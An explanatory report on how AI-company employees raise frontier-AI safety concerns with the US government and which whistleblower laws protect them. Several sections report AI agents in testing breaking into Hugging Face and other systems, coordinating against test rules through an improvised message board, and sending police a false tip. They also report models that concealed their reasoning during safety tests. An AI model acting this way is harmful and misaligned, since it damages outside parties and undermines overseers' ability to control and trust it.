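# How AI company employees seek federal oversight of frontier AI in the United States, and what the government can do

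## Who could oversee frontier AI, and why employees matter

Federal oversight of frontier AI means any way the US Congress or the federal executive watches, questions, tests or restricts a private project to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies, usually called frontier AI developers, run such projects, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As of early December 2026, no general federal law requires them to get a license to train or release a model, and officials depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. Employees matter because of that dependence, since an engineer may see a safety test go wrong weeks before anyone outside the company hears of it. Some employees have taken such concerns to the government, and a few have resigned with a public warning, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, according to The Straits Times'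 *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

### What happens before a release

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, quotes a definition of "frontier" AI that covers general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer builds a better model.

A frontier project usually begins with a training run, in which a company spends weeks or months adjusting a model in a data center, first on text and other data and then on practice tasks with rewards for success. Staff then test the model for both useful and dangerous abilities, sometimes removing safeguards to find the upper limit of what it can do. OpenAI (2026), for example, said in its first statement on the July breach of Hugging Face that it measures hacking ability without the filters it uses on its public products. Staff may meanwhile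 be using the same model for their own research and programming. Public release comes last, and some models are never released.

The model that did most of the damage in July was one of these. OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. A review that starts from a planned release can easily miss such a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains that Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary government access to new models, counts its 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to give a model to outside partners. The order also expects developers to approach the government about models still under development, but in practice the developer's own staff decide whether to do so.

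### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, and takes many steps on its own toward a goal. In 2026, several developers discovered that agents being tested had reached other people's computers.

In the most serious case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible and that they had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network, according to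 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company acknowledged that an internal team had noticed some of the behavior in late May, including an agent using an improvised message board and internet access that the test rules did not allow. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over related problems, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The tests resumed, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff had first noticed the behavior about eight weeks before the public disclosure.

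OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. The review began on 23 July, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. House Democrats soon asked for hearings with the heads of both companies, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had found a fourth case by early September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

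On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites in unexpected ways, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. One agent had retrieved Census data with login credentials it found online, and others had posted SEC data on a forum. The data were public in both cases, and OpenAI said neither was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security firm, separately reported that an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website.

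Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the cases involved federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the agencies and judged the real-world effects minimal. In one case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The incidents range from a serious intrusion to misuse of a web form, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as the same kind of event. Outsiders could see an agent where it touched their systems, but even then Hugging Face could not tell whose it was. The earlier signs were inside OpenAI. That is decent evidence that staff can be the first to see a problem, though it comes from one incident, on one company's own account, and doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Employees can also notice a sign without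 knowing what it means. The team in May saw something odd, but apparently nobody yet understood where it would lead.

### Who could act on a warning

Congress can change the law, and it can investigate under existing law through hearings, document requests and subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will use these tools on federal agencies and also look more closely at developers. Those majorities, which take over in January, are large. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is spread across many committees, and an employee with a concern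 has no single obvious one to approach. House Democrats have discussed a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, is the federal agency closest to the models themselves. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older one remains common. CAISI tests models by agreement with developers. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear political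 influence over the test results, while others think the change could bring the center more weight and money.

Other agencies deal with AI indirectly, through powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which require a federal license to send certain technology abroad or share it with foreign persons. The National Security Agency helps judge how capable a model is at hacking.

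The White House coordinates all this and increasingly acts directly. In October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to recommend how the government should oversee advanced AI. It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

States have their own legislatures and attorneys general, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. It is uncertain how much they will be able to regulate. Members of Congress have not agreed on whether a federal law should override state rules, which is known as preemption, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

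### Why a binding demand needs a statute

A federal official may ask a company for almost anything, but an agency can compel compliance only with a power Congress has granted by statute, and only within that statute's terms. This ordinary principle of American administrative law affects nearly everything the government can do with an employee's warning.

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself require private companies to obtain a license. Executive Order 14409, for example, invokes no statute, according to an analysis in Just Security, which predicts that courts would promptly stop any attempt to build a permit system on it. No court has ruled on this, but the order's text is fairly clear. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting"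 of AI models.

The position had not changed by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. The Associated Press draws a comparison with cars. Federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards, but there is no equivalent regime for frontier models.

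Several writers say that a licensing system already exists in practice. In June, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress argues that after this, the government's testing framework was voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration does now.

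This has some merit, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose access to its own market will think hard before refusing a request. But the export controls were binding because they rested on foreign commerce statutes that carry civil and criminal penalties. A general license would need criteria that apply to everyone and a way to contest a refusal. It is hard to say how close current practice comes to that, because the administration finalized its framework in August but had still not released it when Conner wrote in mid-October.

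### Learning, testing and restricting

It helps to divide oversight into three tasks, because a government can be well equipped for one and nearly helpless at another.

Learning means finding out what a project is doing. The information may come from an employee, a company's notice that something has gone wrong, or documents and testimony that an official demands. Testing means examining a model and its safeguards instead of relying on what someone says about them. Restricting means delaying, limiting or stopping part of a project, such as a training run, a model's use inside the company, or its release.

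The tasks depend on one another. Officials cannot ask to test a prototype they have never heard of, and a worrying test result accomplishes little if nobody has the authority to act on it. Employees contribute mostly to learning, and they cannot give CAISI the power to hold back a model. An employee who can say which test failed, when, and who received the report gives an investigator something specific to ask for.

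Each task can also rest on voluntary cooperation or on legal compulsion. Oversight is compulsory if the government can go to court or impose a penalty when a company declines. Otherwise it is voluntary, even if the company has promised to cooperate.

By that measure, the White House Accord is voluntary. Six technology companies signed it on 29 September, making commitments on internal controls and outside audits. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Baker Botts reports that Trump called it "morally binding". After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the commitments easier to check,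 but the companies face no formal penalty for missing them.

Voluntary arrangements can still change what companies do. Just Security observes that firms often accept them out of self-interest, and that taking part may give large developers influence over the rules and an advantage over smaller rivals. These arrangements are weaker when interests diverge. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what the independent evaluation firms they invite can see, or do without them. A subpoena is slower and more hostile, but a company cannot simply opt out of it.

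Some recent federal action is hard to place on either side. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about its agents' use of government websites, administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. Ghaffary reported the requirement without mentioning any statute behind it, and it is unclear what the officials could do to a company that kept quiet.

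## How employees bring a concern to the government

No federal office is specifically responsible for receiving safety warnings from AI company employees. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a law firm's article, describes a lack of clear and safe ways to report a concern to the federal government. An employee therefore has to choose where to report, and the choice affects who hears the warning, whether anyone has to answer it, and how easily the employer can identify its source.

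How the government can respond also depends on what the employee wants. Some employees describe a problem with one project, such as a test that runs without enough monitoring, and an investigator can check that by asking for the test records. Others want a general policy, such as an international agreement on the pace of AI development. An investigator has little to check in a request like that, and it won't be adopted unless lawmakers or the White House agree with it.

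### Warnings inside the company

An employee who warns a manager or executive can usually include confidential details, because the recipient has a right to see them, but the employer will know who is complaining. Executives generally have no federal duty to act on the warning or pass it on. A written warning does leave a dated record that investigators can ask for.

In late September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. Two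 employees also told the Times that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster."

The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is documented, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. The account also doesn't show that the employees foresaw an attack on another company, or that better monitoring would have prevented one. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This makes the employees' worry look well founded, although OpenAI ran the replay itself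 and already knew what the attack looked like.

Congress seems to have learned of the emails from the Times. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already written to OpenAI about its security, and the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the emails. Casar and 19 other House Democrats pointed out the omission in a second letter on 29 October, citing the Times.

Employees can also go to a journalist. In late November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control some unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarizes the report's claims, including that some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations during safety tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases,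 and Anthropic said it might hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. Anonymity gives such sources some protection, but it also keeps officials from questioning them. Casar responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

### Contacting congressional staff

An employee can call congressional staff confidentially, so that an official can question them without their name appearing in the news. The employee can describe what happened, when, and who else could confirm it. Doing this without handing over documents lowers the risk of breaking a confidentiality agreement but doesn't remove it. Committee staff are often a better choice than the office of the employee's own representative, because committees run most congressional investigations.

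No member of Congress or committee has to respond to an employee who contacts them. Confidentiality depends largely on how careful the staff are, and even a careful office can expose a source by asking the company about something only a few people knew. In 2019 the House created an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds to advise congressional offices on working with whistleblowers, but it does not investigate their complaints.

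Some offices will also be more receptive than others. One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee said anonymously that people who brought "extreme predictions" usually undermined their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The lawmaker also thought it would be a waste for committee staff to study AI in depth if a special AI committee could do it for them. This is one person's view, but it suggests that an employee who reports the date and result of a failed test may get further than one who predicts extinction.

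It is hard to know how often AI company employees make such calls. A successful one may lead to a well-aimed question at a hearing, but nobody outside the office would know that a call had prompted it.

### Complaints to agencies and inspectors general

A formal complaint has to fall under a law that the agency enforces. An employee who thinks a training run is dangerous would need to connect the danger to something the SEC or the FTC polices, such as a company misleading investors or consumers about its safeguards.

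The employee normally submits a written account and any supporting evidence. Agencies choose which tips to pursue, and the employee may hear nothing more. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an employee is easier to identify when only a small team could have known the facts.

Employees have brought a concern to the government at least once, in a 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's restrictive employment agreements. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited press coverage of the complaint in a letter to OpenAI that year, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. They also cited employees who had told The Washington Post that OpenAI "squeezed" its safety testing to launch the GPT-4o model on time.

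Inspectors general are independent watchdogs inside federal agencies who investigate waste, fraud and misconduct in an agency's programs, including the work of its contractors. An employee could tell the Commerce Department's inspector general that federal staff had mishandled a model test, or tell the Defense Department's inspector general that a contractor had lied about a model it sold to the military. A private training run that involved no federal money or staff would usually fall outside their authority. Inspectors general have wide discretion over which complaints to investigate.

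It is uncertain whether the law protects employees who use these routes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had spotted the Hugging Face risk in advance and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect that person.

### Testimony before Congress

A congressional committee can invite someone to testify or compel them with a subpoena. The witness usually submits a written statement and then answers questions, often under oath. Lying to Congress is a crime, so testimony carries more weight than an anonymous article, and members can press the witness on weak points. A witness at a public hearing gives up anonymity, and the committee doesn't have to act on the testimony.

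Four former insiders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta, and Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board. All four had left those companies, which could therefore no longer dismiss them.

Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim was unusually specific, and an investigator could test it against the company's access records. He also said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about highly capable AI on its own, a judgment that can't be tested in the same way. The senators had called the hearing to collect insiders' views on AI oversight. Congress passed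 no general law on frontier AI afterwards.

Committees can also hear people in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to this practice in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They point to the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer organized, which left no comprehensive public record and where neither the press nor the public could assess what participants said. Their complaint is mostly about technology executives' access to senators. An employee who fears dismissal has a better reason to ask to speak in private, but the drawback is similar, since outside experts can't correct a claim they never hear.

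### Open letters

An open letter lets employees speak as a group without revealing anything confidential, but nobody has to answer it. The risk to each signatory depends a good deal on who else signs.

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, its 13 signatories were eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed openly, had earlier refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down after media coverage.

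The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to tell governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, they said, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They made four demands, all addressed to the companies:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested economic benefits.
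- Companies should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

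The anonymous process is most relevant to federal oversight because it would let employees give information to a regulator without revealing their identity. The signatories accepted that once the process existed, employees should use it before going public.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was much larger and addressed the government directly. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of leading AI companies. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and policy tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Automated AI development refers to AI systems building better AI systems.

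This was a fairly open request for a general policy. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The request has no deadline and names no agency, so it would be hard to say when the government had granted or refused it.

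An employee who signs a statement alongside the chief executive takes much less risk than the people who withheld their names in 2024. But a statement that both Amodei and Pachocki could accept was unlikely to tell officials much about a particular problem at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Resigning in public

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of a training run, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that could improve itself beyond human control. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

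Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon first shared his concerns with managers at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise reports that he considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. His broad warning made him useful as a witness to what AI researchers privately believe, but would have given little evidence to an investigator looking for a failed test or a broken rule.

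Other insiders supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two more researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, announced their resignations that week, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

Someone who has resigned can't be fired, but may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement and have to defend their reputation. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision was his own.

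Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a new federal regulator. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The Republicans who controlled the House floor and the White House were not persuaded. Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, The Straits Times reported.

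A public resignation can attract enormous attention, but the person who resigns has little control over what politicians do with it. Coxon wanted something different from most of the proposals above. He told NBC that Congress should insist that the companies regulate themselves for now, while it worked on a longer-term way to slow development. He also thought that a national "kill switch" law would quickly become obsolete. Yet Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his own kill switch bill, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

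### Help from lawyers and whistleblower groups

An employee can speak to a lawyer before choosing any of these routes. The lawyer can advise which documents are safe to keep and which agency has authority over the problem, and can approach an official without naming the client. Attorney-client privilege generally protects what the employee says when seeking legal advice. A conversation with an advocacy group that isn't acting as the employee's lawyer may not be protected.

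Several people and organizations help employees raise concerns. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group without charge, and the Government Accountability Project has long represented whistleblowers in other fields. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) writes as someone who helps AI whistleblowers speak out. They can't make an agency or committee respond, and they don't have to take every case.

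Employees may also want an outside researcher's opinion on whether something they have seen is dangerous, but asking for one can be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers after finding disappearing messages in their chats with an outside safety researcher. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they denied sharing anything confidential.

### Which warnings led to an official step

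The OpenAI emails have the clearest link to a federal response, because Casar and his colleagues cited them when they sent the company 11 sets of questions. This was a modest step, since a letter from individual members of Congress is a request that a company can decline to answer.

Coxon's influence is harder to judge. Two days after his post, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. But both senators based their requests on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Coxon may have affected the timing, but the senators already had enough reason to write.

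The same problem arises with legislation. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes that week's statements from lawmakers as a response to Coxon. Cruz, for example, said he was working on a bill on catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while." Lieu's bill also dated from July. Schumer demanded a briefing after Amodei had published his own call for a slower pace, and the demand covered China's access to chips as well as model testing. Coxon probably made AI more urgent for many members, but several of their ideas were already circulating.

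Coxon personally received one official invitation, though from a body with no federal power. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify, and that he appeared on 5 October with other former insiders.

The influence of the two open letters is harder to trace. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill that would protect warnings about some serious dangers even when no law had been broken. The Right to Warn signatories had complained that such warnings were unprotected, which suggests that their letter had some influence. But the bill came eleven months after the letter, and the SEC complaint and the Senate hearing both took place in between. It is even harder to identify a federal action that resulted from *Pacing the Frontier*.

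Officials also acted several times without any employee's warning. In August, the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web notes that the companies had disclosed all of that summer's incidents themselves. A company's admission gives officials a confirmed event to investigate, which an employee's warning often can't do. Even with the OpenAI emails, Congress asked questions only after the breach had made poor monitoring look serious. In these public cases, federal officials never intervened in a project on an employee's word before something had gone wrong.

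## What protects an employee who reports today

An American company can generally dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Some statutes bar employers from punishing workers for certain reports, called protected disclosures. No federal statute does this specifically for AI company staff. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500. For now, employees depend on older federal laws about investors, government contracts and trade secrets, on general state employment laws, and on one California law that deals with frontier AI directly.

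Each of these statutes protects an employee only if it covers the employer, the subject of the report and the person or body that receives it. An accurate warning about a dangerous model may get no protection because it went to a journalist, or because the employer has no federal contract. Even a statute that applies doesn't prevent a dismissal. It gives the employee a claim afterwards, and the employee may go without a salary while an agency or court considers it.

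| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 18 U.S.C. 1514A | Employees of companies with SEC-registered securities or a duty to file SEC reports, and of their consolidated subsidiaries | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; fraud against shareholders | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs |
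| Dodd-Frank, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h) | People who report to the SEC, whether or not the employer is listed | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of most federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; gross mismanagement, waste, abuse or illegality involving a federal contract or grant | Members of Congress, committee representatives, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, the company's own misconduct investigators | Reinstatement, damages including back pay, legal costs |
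| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The same groups, for the Defense Department and NASA | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| Trade secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Employees, contractors and consultants | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law | A government official or lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade secret claims, but no protection from dismissal |
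| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of a law or regulation | A government agency, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Damages, legal costs, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53, Labor Code 1107.1 | Frontier developers' staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, a colleague with power to investigate | Court orders, legal fees |
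| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees and some independent contractors | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, including Congress | Reinstatement or future pay, lost wages, penalties, sometimes punitive damages |

### An engineer with a doubtful test environment

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer is preparing a test of a model's hacking ability. The test will run in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no route to the internet. The engineer finds a gap in the network controls and believes the model will escape through it, but managers want to start on Monday anyway. The engineer knows of no law that requires a better sandbox.

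As in the example, the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face breach were worried about how the company ran its tests.

### Laws that protect investors

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) applies only if the company has registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. It therefore covers engineers at Meta and at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is listed. It doesn't cover an unlisted developer merely because the company plans to go public, but a stock market listing can extend the protection to the whole staff.

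A public listing alone doesn't help the engineer, because the statute protects reports of fraud and of breaches of SEC rules, and a weak sandbox is neither. But if the company had told shareholders that it tested its models only in isolated systems, the engineer could report that it may have misled investors, with the gap in the network as evidence. An employee needs a reasonable belief that the conduct is a violation and doesn't have to prove fraud first.

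Something like this is plausible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But a statement to the public would defraud investors only if it were false in a way that mattered to people buying or selling the company's securities.

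An employee who suffers retaliation has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department takes more than 180 days to reach a final decision, the employee can go to federal court and ask for a jury. The company can't force the dispute into private arbitration.

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act matters more at an unlisted developer because it protects people who report securities violations whether or not the company is listed. Private companies also sell shares, often to their own staff, and securities law forbids them to lie when they do.

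Employees must report to the SEC to qualify for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a company dismissed an executive who had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him. SEC rules now require employees to report in writing before the retaliation occurs.

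Dodd-Frank also created the SEC's reward program. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money. This gives employees an incentive to report fraud, but they would receive no reward for reporting a dangerous test that involves no securities violation.

### When federal contracts help

The contractor laws are the engineer's best chance under federal law, because they can protect a report even if no law was broken. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects an employee who reports information they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Section 4701 of Title 10 uses the same phrase for employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors.

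On a plain reading, the danger an employee reports does not have to come from the work the government is buying. Section 4712 covers reports of illegality only if it relates to a federal contract or grant, but it sets no such condition for reports of danger, and section 4701 lists danger as a separate ground. So an engineer at a company with one government contract could argue that these laws cover a warning about a purely commercial model. The company would probably answer that Congress meant to protect federal programs, not to regulate everything a contractor does. The wording favors the engineer, but I would not consider the argument safe until courts have applied these laws to a case like this.

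The meaning of "substantial and specific" is somewhat clearer, because federal employees have used the standard for decades. In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe. A general fear that AI will become uncontrollable would probably fail this test. The engineer has a much better case, because the report would describe an identified gap in the network, a capable model and a start date of Monday. The Hugging Face breach also makes the danger easier to believe.

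A harder question is whether a computer intrusion endangers public health or safety. Stealing passwords and copying code is serious, but it doesn't necessarily injure anyone. If the engineer has grounds to think the model could also reach other systems, such as a hospital's, it would help to say so.

The employer also has to count as a contractor, subcontractor or grantee. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced a deal worth up to $200 million with OpenAI Public Sector, a subsidiary of OpenAI. The deal was an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. Section 4701 defines a contractor as "a person awarded a contract with an agency," so whether such a deal qualifies is open to dispute. An engineer employed by a different OpenAI company might also face a dispute about whether their employer is the contractor. Ordinary contracts, subcontracts and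 grants raise fewer doubts. A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI that involves no purchase or grant may not count.

The engineer then needs to report to an eligible recipient, such as an inspector general or the official who manages the contract. Both statutes also list "a Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress," so committee staff are a safer choice than an aide in a member's personal office. Inside the company, the report should go to someone responsible for investigating or correcting misconduct, who might not be the engineer's own manager. Neither statute lists reporters or outside safety researchers.

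If the company retaliates, the employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. The employee can sue if the agency head refuses or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint. The inspector general must generally keep the employee's information confidential, but may need to disclose some of it to investigate. The ban on retaliation also applies when a federal official asks the company to punish the employee, unless the request is a mandatory order that the official has the authority to give.

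Legal 500 points to another law, the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. The act has its own ban on retaliation, but it would help the engineer only if the company had lied to the government to get paid, for instance by falsely certifying the sandbox as secure to collect on a contract.

### If the information is classified

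Only the government can classify information on national security grounds. Marking a document "OpenAI confidential" does not make it classified, and the contractor laws still apply to it.

If the information really is classified, neither section 4712 nor section 4701 gives the engineer a new right to disclose it. Giving classified material to someone without authority to receive it can be a crime, even if the danger is real. The engineer would need to go to an inspector general or another official who has the right clearance and an approved way to receive the material. A phone call or email to a member of Congress or their staff isn't necessarily an approved way.

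Intelligence work creates a second problem, even when the facts aren't classified. Neither contractor law protects a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee discovered the information while working for such an agency under contract. The Defense Department's acquisition rules repeat this exception in *Subpart 203.9*. The National Security Agency (NSA) is both part of the Defense Department and an intelligence agency, so section 4701 probably wouldn't help the engineer if they found the gap while preparing a model for an NSA contract.

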